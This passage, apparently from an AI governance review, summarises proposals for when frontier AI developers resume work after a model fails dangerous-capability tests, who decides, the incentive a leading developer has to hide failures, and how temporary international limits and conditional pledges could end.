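Alaga and Schuett propose that a model that fails its tests should have to pass harder and more varied ones before work resumes. The decision to resume could be made by each developer, by all of them together, by an auditor or by a regulator. If each developer decides for itself, the one whose model failed will probably resume last. That developer will often be the leader, since its models reach dangerous capabilities first, so it would have a reason to hide the failure. If everyone has to wait for that developer, it loses less by reporting the danger,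 but how soon its rivals can resume depends on how quickly it works.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that most proposed limits on AI are temporary, because a permanent limit would also give up AI's benefits, and that the best way to end a limit depends on what the agreement restricts. If the agreement restricts computing power, raising the limit in steps, with tests at each step, would reduce the jump in capability when the limit ends.

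A conditional pledge needs a separate rule for how it ends if an outsider catches up or a signer cheats. The signers would then resume development before solving the problem that made them stop, so the agreement should specify which safeguards stay in force while they race again.
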